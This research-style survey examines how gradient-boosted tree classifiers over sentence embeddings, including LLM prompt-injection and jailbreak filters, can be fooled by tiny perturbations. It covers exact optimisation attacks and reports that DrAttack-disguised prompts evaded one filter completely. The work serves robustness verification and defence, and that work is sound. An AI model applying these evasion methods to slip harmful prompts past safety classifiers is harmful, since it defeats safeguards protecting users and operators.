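# Adversarial robustness of gradient-boosted tree classifiers on sentence embeddings

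## What is a boosted-tree classifier on sentence embeddings, and what counts as an attack on it?

A text classifier sorts text into classes, such as spam and ordinary mail, or harmful and harmless requests to a chatbot. Developers can build one with little compute by joining two parts. The first is a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns text of any length into a fixed-length list of numbers called a sentence embedding. The second is a boosted-tree classifier, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees to compute a class from those numbers (the embedding's coordinates). Developers usually take a ready-made encoder and leave it unchanged, so they only need to train the trees.

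An adversarial attack on such a system is a deliberate change to the input that makes the system give the wrong class. Researchers have studied these attacks on boosted trees mostly with images and tabular data. When they have tested boosted trees on sentence embeddings, they have mainly measured accuracy on ordinary texts.

### From a text to a class

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete system of this kind, a filter that screens prompts before they reach a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. The filter first decodes any part of the prompt that is in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random letters and digits. It then puts the label "query:" in front and passes the text to BGE-small, an encoder with about 33 million parameters. The encoder computes one vector for each token (a word or a piece of a word), averages these vectors,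 and divides the average by its length. The result is 384 numbers whose squares add up to 1.

These numbers are small. A typical coordinate of a 384-number vector of length 1 has a size of about 1/√384, or 0.05. Some commercial embeddings have 1,536 coordinates, which reduces the typical size to about 0.026.

The vector then goes to the classifier. Ahmed and colleagues tried seven, one of which was XGBoost, the widely used open-source library that Chen and Guestrin (2016), in *XGBoost*, introduced. Their XGBoost model has 250 trees, and each tree asks at most four questions in a row. A question compares one coordinate with one split threshold, for example "is coordinate 17 below 0.031?", and the answer sends the vector to the left or the right branch. After the last question the vector arrives at a leaf, which holds a number. The 250 leaf numbers add up to the ensemble score F, and the logistic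 function

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−F))

turns the score into a probability that the prompt is harmful. The filter blocks the prompt if p is at least 0.25, which is the same as blocking it if F is at least about −1.1. Anyone who wants a harmful prompt to pass has to bring the sum below that line.

### How boosting builds the sum

Training adds the trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects the sum of the trees before it. For a training text with label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and current predicted probability p of being harmful, the usual logistic loss has slope g = p − y and curvature h = p(1 − p) at the current sum. Chen and Guestrin's method uses these two numbers for each text to build the next tree. A text that the current sum classifies confidently and correctly has a g near 0, while a confident mistake has a g near 1 or −1, so the next tree mostly corrects the mistakes.

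Let G and H be the sums of g and h over all the texts in one leaf. The best output for that leaf is −G/(H + λ), where λ is a penalty that keeps outputs small. To decide whether to split the leaf in two, the algorithm computes how much the split would reduce the loss:

Gain = ½ [ G_L²/(H_L + λ) + G_R²/(H_R + λ) − (G_L + G_R)²/(H_L + H_R + λ) ] − γ

L and R stand for the left and right halves. XGBoost's tutorial, *Introduction to Boosted Trees*, explains the formula as the score of the new left leaf plus the score of the new right leaf, minus the score of the undivided leaf, minus a fixed penalty γ for the extra leaf. For each coordinate, the algorithm sorts the texts by their value and scans the possible thresholds from left to right. It then keeps the split with the highest gain across all coordinates. On large datasets, a faster version tries only thresholds at certain percentiles.

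Suppose a leaf holds 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, all with p = 0.5, so every g is −0.5 or 0.5 and every h is 0.25. A threshold sends 80 of the harmful and 20 of the harmless texts to the left. Then G_L is −30, G_R is 30, and both H values are 25. With λ = 1, the gain is 900/26, or about 34.6, minus γ. The left leaf's output is 30/26, or about 1.15, and the right leaf's is about −1.15. Before adding the tree to the sum, XGBoost multiplies its outputs by a shrinkage factor, which Ahmed and colleagues set to 0.05. The resulting outputs of about ±0.058 would move a probability of 0.50 only to 0.51 or 0.49, so many trees must agree for the classifier to reach a confident verdict.

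The path to a leaf in a trained tree restricts only the coordinates tested along it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, describe the region belonging to a leaf as a box, with one interval for each coordinate and walls at right angles to the axes. In a tree of depth four, a leaf's box has walls in at most four of the 384 coordinates and is unlimited in the others. If the boxes of a set of leaves, one from each tree, overlap, the overlap is also a box. Every vector inside it gets the same value from each tree, and therefore the same ensemble score.

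The classifier's score is therefore constant inside each box of the 384-dimensional embedding space and can jump at each wall. Moving one coordinate across a threshold, even slightly, can change the output of every tree that uses that threshold. Ahmed and colleagues' model can have up to 15 thresholds per tree and 3,750 in all, or about ten per coordinate on average.

All this holds for random forests too. A random forest also combines the outputs of a set of trees, and differs from boosted trees only in training, which grows the trees independently. Attacks and proofs that rely only on the boxes apply to both.

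### Why people combine the two parts, and how well it works

The main attraction of these classifiers is that they are fast and easy to update. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests on a modest graphics processor, the encoder took 35 milliseconds per prompt, and the encoder and XGBoost together took about 45. Other overheads raised XGBoost's average end-to-end time to 86 milliseconds. They report 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2, a filter that is itself a large language model. Galinkin and Sablotny (2025), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, point out that when the attacks in circulation change, the operator has to retrain only a light classifier, not the encoder.

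Another argument for trees is based on the shape of the data. In *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, Ayub and Majumdar (2024) projected embeddings of malicious and benign prompts onto two dimensions, saw no straight line that would separate them, and concluded that trees should do better than linear models. Their classification scores are better evidence for this than the plots, which are weak support because the two main directions in their data kept only about a quarter of the variance.

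Ayub and Majumdar wanted to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker writes instructions meant to override those of the application's developer. They collected 467,057 distinct prompts, of which 23.5% were malicious, and computed embeddings with three encoders. They trained logistic regression (a linear model), XGBoost and a random forest on 80% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. Their main measure was the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random benign one; guessing gives 0.5. The random forest did best with every encoder. Its highest AUC was 0.764, on OpenAI's 1,536-number embeddings, where XGBoost reached 0.726 and logistic regression 0.637. The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were much higher, at 0.867 for the random forest, 0.836 for XGBoost and 0.800 for logistic regression, but they deserve little weight because another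 detector in the same comparison had an F1 of 0.860 with an AUC of 0.500.

Galinkin and Sablotny trained classifiers to detect jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training. They had 17,085 examples, 1,580 of them jailbreaks, and used four encoders whose embeddings have 768 to 4,096 coordinates. The best XGBoost model in a grid search over tree depth and number of trees had 2,048 trees of depth 2. Each tree has at most three thresholds, and each leaf restricts at most two coordinates. They printed results only for the strongest detectors, which did not include XGBoost, so this model's performance is unknown. A random forest did best on three of the four embeddings, and a neural network did best on the fourth. The highest F1 score on their own test data was 0.833, from a random forest.

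The same forest scored 0.960 on JailbreakHub, a public set of real jailbreaks, and 0.283 on ToxicChat, where it missed 81% of the jailbreaks. JailbreakHub and most of the training data come from the same research group's collection, so the lower score is probably the better estimate of the forest's performance on unfamiliar prompts.

The ranking in both papers is now out of date. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, classified whole sessions in which an AI agent used outside tools, pooling each session's embeddings into 1,536 numbers. XGBoost and the random forest tied on the main dataset, RAS-Eval. The forest led on ATBench, and XGBoost led slightly on a mixture of sources. In Ahmed and colleagues' test, XGBoost, the random forest and logistic regression all tied.

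| Test (AUC) | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayub and Majumdar, OpenAI, 1,536 coordinates | 0.637 | 0.726 | 0.764 |
| Ayub and Majumdar, GTE, 1,024 coordinates | 0.612 | 0.690 | 0.731 |
| Ayub and Majumdar, MiniLM, 384 coordinates | 0.608 | 0.687 | 0.730 |
| Zavrak, RAS-Eval | 0.917 | 0.975 | 0.974 |
| Zavrak, ATBench | 0.743 | 0.758 | 0.784 |
| Zavrak, mixed sources | 0.956 | 0.986 | 0.982 |
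| Ahmed and colleagues, 384 coordinates | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.984 |

The differences between rows reflect the datasets more than the classifiers. For instance, Ahmed and colleagues took all their benign training and test prompts from a single collection, so a classifier can score well partly by recognising that collection. In their test, two other boosted-tree programs, LightGBM and HistGradientBoosting, did slightly better than XGBoost, each with an AUC of 0.990.

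Tree classifiers do not always outperform linear models on embeddings. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) trained LightGBM on features from the language model BERT and got an AUC of 0.906, against 0.912 for logistic regression, a gap well within the variation between their 30 runs. LightGBM on plain word statistics reached 0.987, and a BERT model trained in full for the task reached 0.997. *NYUAD at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026) reports that a linear model beat random forests on every embedding at sorting Arabic prompts into seven categories. Some developers combine classifiers instead of choosing one. In *Unibuc* (2026), a system for detecting AI-written text, XGBoost is one of four classifiers that vote on the same embeddings.

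The main reasons to use boosted trees on embeddings are speed and convenience. Their accuracy is often good but seldom clearly the best. None of these scores measures robustness, because they count errors on texts that nobody had tailored to fool the classifier being tested. Even the disguised prompts that Ahmed and colleagues tried were made with methods for fooling the language model behind the filter.

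### What counts as an attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), a taxonomy that the US standards agency NIST published in March 2025, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The relevant attacks here are evasion attacks, in which the attacker leaves the trained model unchanged and alters an input so that the model misclassifies it. A precise definition of such an attack must specify where the attacker acts, what the attacker knows, and how to measure the change.

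An attacker can change either the embedding or the text. To change the embedding x, the attacker adds a perturbation δ and passes x + δ to the trees. This requires a way to alter the encoder's output before it reaches the trees, for example in a service where users' devices compute the embeddings and send them in. Most research on tree ensembles assumes this access, whether or not it is realistic. In *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016) change the features directly and put no limit on the attacker's information, to measure the model's own worst-case robustness.

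An attacker who changes the text can only produce reachable embeddings, meaning vectors that the encoder gives for some actual text. A guarantee against every vector within some distance also covers every reachable one within that distance. It does not cover every rewording, because a text attacker has no reason to keep the change in the vector small as long as the new text still serves its purpose. Ahmed and colleagues tested 60 prompts that followed DrAttack, a method that hides a harmful request inside a harmless-looking frame. Their best classifier, HistGradientBoosting, caught none of them at the default threshold.

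Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including every tree, threshold and leaf value. In a score-only attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the score or probability. In a label-only attack, the attacker sees only the predicted class, so a filter that either blocks or allows a prompt gives one bit per query. The best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best attack of either other kind, because a white-box attacker can ignore the extra knowledge.

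A norm combines the changes to the 384 coordinates into one number, the size of the overall change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, the square root of the sum of squares. The ℓ0 norm is the number of coordinates that change. Kantchelian and colleagues note that minimising ℓ0 gives a few changes of any size, while minimising ℓ∞ gives tiny changes spread over many coordinates. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the stated norm.

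An attack budget has to be judged against the scale of the features. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) allows an ℓ∞ change of 0.3 on images of handwritten digits, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. On a 384-number embedding of length 1, where a typical coordinate is about 0.05, the same budget would let an attacker replace practically the whole vector. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 is closer to a small change. If the attacker changes all 384 coordinates by 0.01, the embedding moves an ℓ2 distance of 0.01 × √384, or about 0.20, compared with 1.41 between two embeddings at right angles to each other.

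### Measuring robustness, and why a failed attack proves nothing

For one input x with the correct class y, the minimal adversarial distance is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong:

r* = min ‖δ‖ such that the class of x + δ is not y

If the classifier gets x wrong, r* is 0. The robust error at budget ε is the share of test inputs with r* at most ε. It therefore includes the ordinary errors and never decreases as ε grows.

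Researchers cannot expect to compute r* quickly for every input when the ensemble is large, so in practice they bound the robust error from below and above. A successful attack finds a change that flips the class, so r* is at most the size of that change. The share of inputs that are either misclassified without an attack or successfully attacked within the budget is a lower bound on the robust error. A proof shows that no change within the budget flips the class. The share of inputs without such a proof, called the certified robust error, is an upper bound.

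Suppose a classifier gets 60 of 1,000 test texts wrong, an attack on the vectors flips another 240, and a proof method proves 550 robust. The robust error is then between 30% and 45%. The remaining 150 texts are undecided, because the attack did not flip them and the proof method did not prove them robust. A fast proof method may use loose bounds, so its failure on a text does not mean the text is vulnerable.

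People are more often tempted to make the opposite mistake and count the undecided texts as safe because an attack failed on them. If the budget lets an attacker cross just one threshold in each of 100 coordinates, the allowed region can contain up to 2^100 boxes, about 10^30, each with its own score. An attack that tries 10,000 changes checks almost none of them, and one box with the wrong class is enough to make the text unsafe. Andriushchenko and Hein note that many neural-network defences looked strong against existing attacks until someone built a better one.

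## Why can a small change flip a boosted-tree classifier?

A boosted-tree classifier tests which side of a threshold a coordinate lies on, regardless of its distance from the threshold. An embedding can lie just beyond many thresholds at once. Small changes to a few coordinates then reverse several tests, which together can change the class. Ordinary training does little to prevent this because it chooses thresholds that separate the training texts well, regardless of how close the texts lie to them.

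This mechanism works the same way for any list of numbers, including a sentence embedding. The measurements of its strength all come from images and tabular data, so the measured distances do not carry over directly to embeddings.

### What happens at a single threshold

A stump, which is a tree with a single split, might add 0.4 to the ensemble score if coordinate 17 is above 0.031 and subtract 0.4 otherwise. Lowering the coordinate from 0.2 to 0.0311 does not change the score, but lowering it further to 0.0309 reduces the score by 0.8.

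A linear model multiplies each coordinate by a weight, so a small change to one coordinate has a small effect unless the weight is large. The weight would have to be 4,000 to turn a change of 0.0002 into a drop of 0.8, as the stump does.

In a deeper tree, crossing a threshold sends the vector down a different branch, where the tree may test other coordinates. The new leaf can hold a very different number from the old one, even though the vector has hardly changed.

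### Why training puts thresholds close to the data

The gain formula that XGBoost uses to choose a split depends only on which texts fall on each side. If every text moved closer to the threshold but stayed on its own side, the gain would be the same.

*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with ten points on a plane. A horizontal line classifies eight of them correctly and a vertical line only seven, so ordinary training selects the horizontal line. But all ten points lie so close to the horizontal line that small changes to their positions can cause it to misclassify every one. The vertical line still classifies its seven points correctly after the same changes.

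Training programs often place a threshold halfway between two neighbouring training values, so the gap between those values limits how far the threshold can be from the nearest text. Suppose 10,000 texts have values spread evenly over a range of 0.2 in one coordinate. Neighbouring values are then 0.00002 apart on average, and a threshold halfway between them is 0.00001 from the nearest text. In a coordinate that varies continuously, almost any useful threshold will have some texts very near it. A small change is most likely to flip the classification of a text that lies near many thresholds at once.

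### How small crossings add up

Suppose a classifier consists of five stumps, each testing a different coordinate of a unit-length embedding. Each stump adds 0.4 above its threshold and subtracts 0.4 below it, and a positive total means "harmful". One text's embedding exceeds the five thresholds by 0.004, 0.006, 0.009, 0.015 and 0.030. Its total is +2.0, which gives a 0.88 probability of "harmful".

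Each threshold crossing lowers the score by 0.8, because the stump switches from adding 0.4 to subtracting it. Three crossings are enough to make the score negative. The attacker lowers the three coordinates closest to their thresholds by just over 0.004, 0.006 and 0.009, which brings the score to −0.4.

| Largest change allowed to any coordinate (ℓ∞) | Thresholds within reach | Lowest score the attacker can get |
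|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0 | +2.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | +1.2 |
| 0.007 | 2 | +0.4 |
| 0.010 | 3 | −0.4 |
| 0.016 | 4 | −1.2 |
| 0.031 | 5 | −2.0 |

The successful change has an ℓ0 size of 3, an ℓ∞ size of just over 0.009, and an ℓ2 size of √(0.004² + 0.006² + 0.009²), or about 0.0115. The cosine similarity between the old and new vectors stays near 0.9999, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. By this measure, the usual one for comparing embeddings, the two are practically identical. There may be no real text that has the new embedding.

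A full-size model has many more thresholds, and each usually matters less. The prompt filter that Ahmed and colleagues built has 250 trees of depth four, so each prompt goes through up to 1,000 comparisons. Suppose that a tenth of these are within 0.01 of reversing, and that half of those reversals would lower the score by 0.05 each. An attacker who made all 50 helpful reversals would lower the score by 2.5, taking a prompt from a probability of 0.80 to about 0.25, the filter's blocking threshold.

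The true shares could be quite different from the ones assumed here. Some of the reversals would also conflict, because two thresholds on the same coordinate can require moves in opposite directions. But the calculation shows that shrinkage, which makes each tree's contribution small, does not by itself protect the classifier.

### Why a confident score can be easy to flip

The score margin is how far the ensemble's score lies on the correct side of the decision threshold. The minimal adversarial distance is how far the input has to move before the predicted class changes. An input with a large score margin can still have a small adversarial distance.

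In the five-stump example, a second text might lie 0.030 above every threshold. It would have the same score as the first text, +2.0, but flipping it would require an ℓ∞ change of just over 0.030, more than three times as large. A third text might lie 0.030 above three thresholds and below the other two. Its score would be only +0.4, a probability of 0.60, and a single crossing would flip it, but that crossing would also require a change of just over 0.030. The classifier is therefore less confident about the third text than about the first, even though flipping the third takes a larger change.

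Boosting optimizes the score margin, so the loss falls as a point's score moves further to the correct side, however close the point is to the nearest split threshold. Andriushchenko and Hein show the result on small two-dimensional datasets. Their ordinary boosted models classify every training point correctly, but the decision boundary passes very close to some of the points. Their robustly trained models also classify every point correctly, with a much wider gap between the points and the boundary.

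*Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* (Einziger, Goldstein et al., 2019) introduces VeriGB, a tool that translates a boosted-tree model into a logical formula, then either proves that no change within a given size alters the predicted class or finds one that does. One of the paper's models classified a handwritten "1" correctly with 95% confidence. After changes of at most 3 brightness levels out of 256 to each pixel, it classified the image as a "7" with 90% confidence.

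Einziger and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor guide to robustness. Their example proves that a small change can flip even a high-confidence prediction, but they did not report how closely confidence and robustness are related across many inputs. Some relation is likely, since reversing a higher score usually requires crossing more split thresholds. An operator could reasonably treat a low score as a warning sign, but not a high score as proof of safety.

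### How tree ensembles compare with other classifiers

Kantchelian and colleagues tested whether trees are more brittle than other models by training seven classifiers to tell handwritten 2s from 6s, using 11,876 training images of 784 pixels each. The boosted model, which had 1,000 trees of depth four, misclassified 0.25% of the test images. A neural network and a support vector machine (a classifier that compares an input with stored training examples) had the same error rate. The random forest and the convex polytope machine (which combines 30 linear classifiers for each class) each had an error rate of 0.20%, and two linear models had 1.5%.

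They then took 100 test images that all the models classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would fool each model, as measured by the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the coordinates. The boosted trees and the random forest were the easiest to fool in every norm. Even the linear models, which made about six times as many ordinary errors as the boosted trees, were harder to fool.

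The distances appear only in a chart, but Chen and colleagues later trained boosted trees on the same task with the same number of trees, depth and shrinkage. They found an average minimal ℓ∞ distance of 0.064 over 100 images, on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 16 brightness levels out of 255.

In Kantchelian's doctoral thesis, *Taming Evasions in Machine Learning Based Detection Pipelines*, a specially hardened tree ensemble was five times less susceptible than ordinary tree ensembles and two times less susceptible than the convex polytope machine. Ordinary tree ensembles were therefore about two and a half times as susceptible as the convex polytope machine. These ratios probably refer to the number of changed pixels, because in the earlier paper the hardening helped only in the ℓ0 norm.

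For the trees, the linear models and the convex polytope machine, Kantchelian and colleagues used a solver that finds the smallest change that flips the prediction. For the neural network and the support vector machine, they used searches that can miss it, so those two models may be more brittle than they appeared. This does not affect the result that trees are more brittle than linear models, but that result comes from one image task. Nobody has shown that the same ranking holds on sentence embeddings.

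### Where ordinary models put their thresholds

Researchers can read a tree model's decision rules directly, unlike a neural network's. Andriushchenko and Hein plotted the thresholds of boosted trees trained on the same 2s and 6s. In the ordinary model, almost all the thresholds were very close to 0 or 1, the ends of the brightness scale. In the robust model, most were between 0.3 and 0.7.

The difference arises because more than 80% of the pixels in the images are fully black or fully white. A threshold just above 0 separates black pixels from all others, but a threshold of 0.5 often separates the training images about as well. The gain formula does not reward a threshold for being farther from the pixel values. Raising a black pixel by one brightness level moves it past a threshold of 0.002, while crossing a threshold of 0.5 requires a change of half the scale.

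Embedding coordinates are unlikely to show the same pattern, because their values do not cluster at two extremes. This may make the problem harder to fix. On the digit images, training can move a threshold into the nearly empty middle of the scale with little loss of accuracy. A typical embedding coordinate has no such gap, so moving a threshold away from some texts' values brings it closer to others.

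### Whether shallow trees are more robust

Einziger and colleagues also compared five models of different shapes, all trained on handwritten digits and with accuracies of 95.6% to 95.8%. They tested each model on 200 images, allowing each pixel to change by at most one brightness level out of 256.

| Tree depth | Number of trees | Proved robust | Fooled | Undecided after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
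| 4 | 100 | 53% | 44% | 3% |
| 5 | 65 | 52% | 47% | 1% |
| 7 | 40 | 52% | 47.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 20 | 39.5% | 60.5% | 0% |
| 20 | 18 | 27.5% | 72.5% | 0% |

The deepest models were clearly the least robust, though robustness was almost the same at depths four and seven. One plausible reason is that a deep tree compares a vector with more thresholds on its way to a leaf, and a change that crosses any of them sends the vector to a different leaf. But the deeper models also had fewer trees, so the experiment does not separate the effect of depth from the effect of the number of trees.

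Einziger and colleagues' other results are mixed. With 20 trees and the same budget, increasing the depth from 3 to 8 raised the share of images proved robust from 16.5% to 39.5% and the accuracy from 87.9% to 94.8%, so a shallow model that fits the data badly is not necessarily robust. In models that predicted house prices, where accuracy was similar throughout, both deeper trees and more trees reduced robustness.

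Andriushchenko and Hein's results on eight datasets also only partly support using shallow trees for robustness. The table shows the robust error of their ordinary models.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary error, depth 4 | Robust error, stumps | Robust error, depth 2 | Robust error, depth 4 | Robust error, depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 0.3 | 0.7% | 98.5% | 81.0% | 81.0% | 84.7% |
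| Diabetes, 0.05 | 22.7% | 54.5% | 44.8% | 55.2% | 83.1% |
| RNA sequences, 0.025 | 3.4% | 42.8% | 37.0% | 41.6% | 49.0% |
| Digits 1 and 5, 0.3 | 0.1% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 90.7% | 92.6% |
| Digits 2 and 6, 0.3 | 0.4% | 99.9% | 100% | 89.6% | 95.1% |
| Sandals and sneakers, 0.1 | 1.7% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Speed limit 100 and roadworks signs, 0.031 | 0.9% | 9.9% | 13.4% | 6.0% | 19.7% |
| Speed limits 30 and 70, 0.031 | 14.2% | 53.7% | 29.4% | 31.4% | 40.0% |

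Trees of depth 8 had higher robust error than trees of depth 4 on all eight datasets, and the highest of any depth tested on four of them. Stumps, which are trees of depth 1, had higher robust error than trees of depth 2 on four datasets. Developers who want a more robust model therefore have some reason to avoid very deep trees, but they cannot rely on a small depth alone.

The table also shows that ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. At depth four, the model for sandals and sneakers misclassifies 1.7% of ordinary test images, but small changes can make it misclassify almost all of them. The model for speed limit 100 and roadworks signs has a robust error of only 6.0%, so robustness depends heavily on the data and on how large a change is allowed.

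### Abrupt reversals along one coordinate

Sometimes the score falls and then rises again as a single coordinate increases slightly. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) calls this a glitch and gives the example of a university that rejects students with grades of 8.6 and 8.7 but accepts one with 8.65.

A glitch consists of three inputs that differ in only one coordinate, where the middle input's score is either lower or higher than both of the others. Chandra and colleagues measure how abrupt a glitch is by dividing the smaller of the two jumps in score by the distance between the outer inputs, so a narrow, deep dip counts as a large glitch.

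Two trees are enough to produce a glitch, a small range of inputs where the predicted class flips and then flips back. Suppose the first tree lowers the score by 1 when a coordinate rises above 0.031, and the second raises it by 1 when the same coordinate rises above 0.033. If the score is +0.6 below the first threshold and above the second, it is −0.4 between them. Chandra and colleagues state that the two thresholds must belong to different trees. This holds if no tree tests the same coordinate twice on one path, but a tree that does can produce a glitch by itself.

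A search tool called Vikriti found glitches in nearly every model examined. In one XGBoost model for diagnosing breast cancer, the predicted chance of malignancy dropped sharply and then rose again as one measure of cell deformity increased. Three cancer specialists confirmed that this made no medical sense.

Most small changes that fool a classifier do not involve a glitch. Chandra and colleagues searched near 2,200 test points of one tabular model and found 258 cases where a small change altered the class, but only 34 glitches. Three of their ten models had no glitches near the sampled points, although one of those three had 2,352 cases where a small change altered the class. Glitches are an extreme form of the brittleness of tree ensembles, and removing them would leave most of that brittleness in place.

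A glitch is also harder to interpret in an embedding. Doctors expect more deformed cells to mean a higher risk of cancer, but a single embedding coordinate usually has no such meaning. A reversal is therefore not necessarily a mistake, though a very narrow one is still suspicious. Chandra and colleagues suspect that most glitches arise where training data are scarce, but have not yet tested this.

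### Whether the lack of a gradient protects trees

Many attacks on neural networks follow the gradient, which measures how the output changes when each input number changes slightly. As *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) explains, these attacks do not work on tree ensembles, because a tree ensemble's score changes only in steps. Between steps the gradient is zero, so it gives the attacker no direction. The "gradient" in gradient boosting is instead the slope of the loss, which training uses to build each new tree.

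This property does not make trees more robust than neural networks, though Chen and colleagues note that it might lead people to believe so. In the five-stump example, the gradient at the original embedding is zero, yet an ℓ2 change of about 0.0115 flips the class. An attacker who knows the thresholds can compare their distances from the embedding instead of using the gradient.

Chen and colleagues also attacked ordinary boosted trees on eleven datasets with a method that needs no gradient and uses only the predicted class. It eventually caused a misclassification for every correctly classified input they tried. On handwritten digits from 0 to 9, the average ℓ∞ change required was 0.072, compared with 0.373 for trees they had trained for robustness. Neither kind of tree has a useful gradient, so the difference must come from where the thresholds are and what the leaves contain.

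The missing gradient can still make a model look safer than it is, because attackers must use searches that may miss the smallest change that flips the prediction. On the 2s and 6s, the method that uses only the predicted class needed an average change of 0.168, while the exact solver found that 0.064 was enough. Relying on the first method alone would have overestimated the average smallest change by a factor of 2.6.

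## How is the smallest fooling change found when the model is known?

An attacker who knows every tree can translate the model into linear equations and inequalities, then use an optimisation program to find the smallest change that flips the class. This method is exact, but for boosted models with hundreds of trees it can take from seconds to about an hour per input. Faster searches take less than half a second and still find changes that fool the model, but those changes can be about twice as large as necessary. These figures come from images and tabular data, and nobody appears to have published equivalent ones for sentence embeddings.

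### Why the problem is hard

The optimal evasion problem, as Kantchelian and colleagues call it, is to find the closest input with a different predicted class. If the original input is correctly classified, the distance to that input is the minimal adversarial distance.

The smallest fooling change is easy to find for a single tree. Each leaf has a box, and an attacker can find the nearest point of a box by moving every coordinate that lies outside its interval to the nearest end of that interval. The attacker does this for each leaf of the other class and takes the nearest point. A tree of depth four has only 16 leaves to check. With 250 such trees, the number of leaf combinations is 16^250. Most are impossible because their boxes do not overlap, but far too many remain to check one by one.

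Kantchelian and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, using a standard problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. The proof turns any formula with m clauses into a tree ensemble:

1. Each variable becomes a coordinate, where a value above 0.5 means "true".
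2. Each clause becomes a tree that tests the clause's three variables, one per level. Exactly one path through the tree makes the clause false.
3. The leaf at the end of that path holds −m. Every other leaf holds +1.

In a formula with m clauses, the tree for "A or not B or C" outputs −m if A is false, B is true and C is false, and +1 otherwise. If an input satisfies every clause, the ensemble score is m. If it violates at least one, the score is at most −m + (m − 1) = −1. An input with a positive score therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so deciding whether one exists is at least as hard as deciding whether the formula can be solved. A proposed input can be checked quickly by running it through the trees, so the problem is NP-complete, and no algorithm can solve every case quickly unless P = NP.

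The proof concerns whether any input with a positive score exists, at any distance. For a trained classifier, this question is usually trivial because the attacker has examples of both classes. It is harder to find such an input close to the original. The proof also covers only the worst case. Trained ensembles may be much easier to search than ones built from 3-SAT formulas, so Kantchelian and colleagues built an exact solver.

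### The mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer linear program minimises a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Kantchelian and colleagues' program has up to three kinds of variable:

- A predicate variable p for each distinct comparison "coordinate k is below τ". It is 1 if the comparison is true for the changed input and 0 if not. Trees that make the same comparison share the variable.
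- A leaf variable l for each leaf. It is 1 if the changed input reaches that leaf and 0 if not.
- A bound b, which only the ℓ∞ norm needs.

The changed input itself does not appear. The predicate variables determine which interval each coordinate lies in, and the intervals determine the score.

Four groups of constraints make the variables describe a possible input of the wrong class. If a coordinate has thresholds τ₁ < τ₂ < … < τ_K, then a value below one threshold is also below all the higher ones, so

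p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_K

Within each tree, the leaf variables add up to 1. At the root, the comparison must agree with the side on which the active leaf lies:

(sum of l on the true side) = p = 1 − (sum of l on the false side)

At every other node the two equalities become inequalities:

(sum of l on the true side) ≤ p ≤ 1 − (sum of l on the false side)

They are weaker because the input may never reach that node, in which case the tree does not restrict p. The last constraint is the misclassification itself. If the original score is negative and leaf i holds the value v_i, the constraint is

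Σ v_i l_i ≥ 0

If the original score is positive, the inequality reverses. To get past Ahmed and colleagues' prompt filter, the attacker would require a sum below about −1.1.

Only the predicate variables have to be declared as integers. Once they are 0 or 1, the constraints force the leaf variables to be 0 or 1 too, so the solver has fewer variables to branch on.

The objective measures the size of the change. K thresholds divide a coordinate into K + 1 intervals, numbered from 0 at the bottom. Let c_m be the cost of moving the coordinate to the nearest point of interval m, which is 0 for the interval it already occupies. The coordinate's cost is then

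c_K + Σ (c_{i−1} − c_i) p_i, summed over i = 1 to K

If the changed value lies in interval m, then p_{m+1} to p_K are 1 and the rest are 0, so all terms cancel except c_m. For the ℓ0 norm, c_m is 1 for every interval except the original one. For ℓ1 it is the distance moved, and for ℓ2 it is the squared distance. For these three norms, the program minimises the sum of c_m over all coordinates. For ℓ∞, it requires each coordinate's distance to be at most b and minimises b.

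### A worked example with two coordinates

Kantchelian and colleagues illustrate the program with a tree much like this one. The root tests whether x₀ is below 2. If it is, the next node tests whether x₀ is below 1. Otherwise, the next node tests whether x₁ is below 1. The predicate variables for these three tests are p₀, p₁ and p₂. The original input, (0, 3), reaches leaf 1 and scores −2.

| Part of the program | ℓ0 version for this tree |
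|---|---|
| Objective | minimise 1 − p₁ + p₂ |
| Thresholds in order | p₁ ≤ p₀ |
| One active leaf | l₁ + l₂ + l₃ + l₄ = 1 |
| Root | l₁ + l₂ = p₀ = 1 − (l₃ + l₄) |
| Left node | l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂ |
| Right node | l₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₄ |
| Wrong class | −2l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0 |
| Allowed values | each p is 0 or 1; each l is between 0 and 1 |

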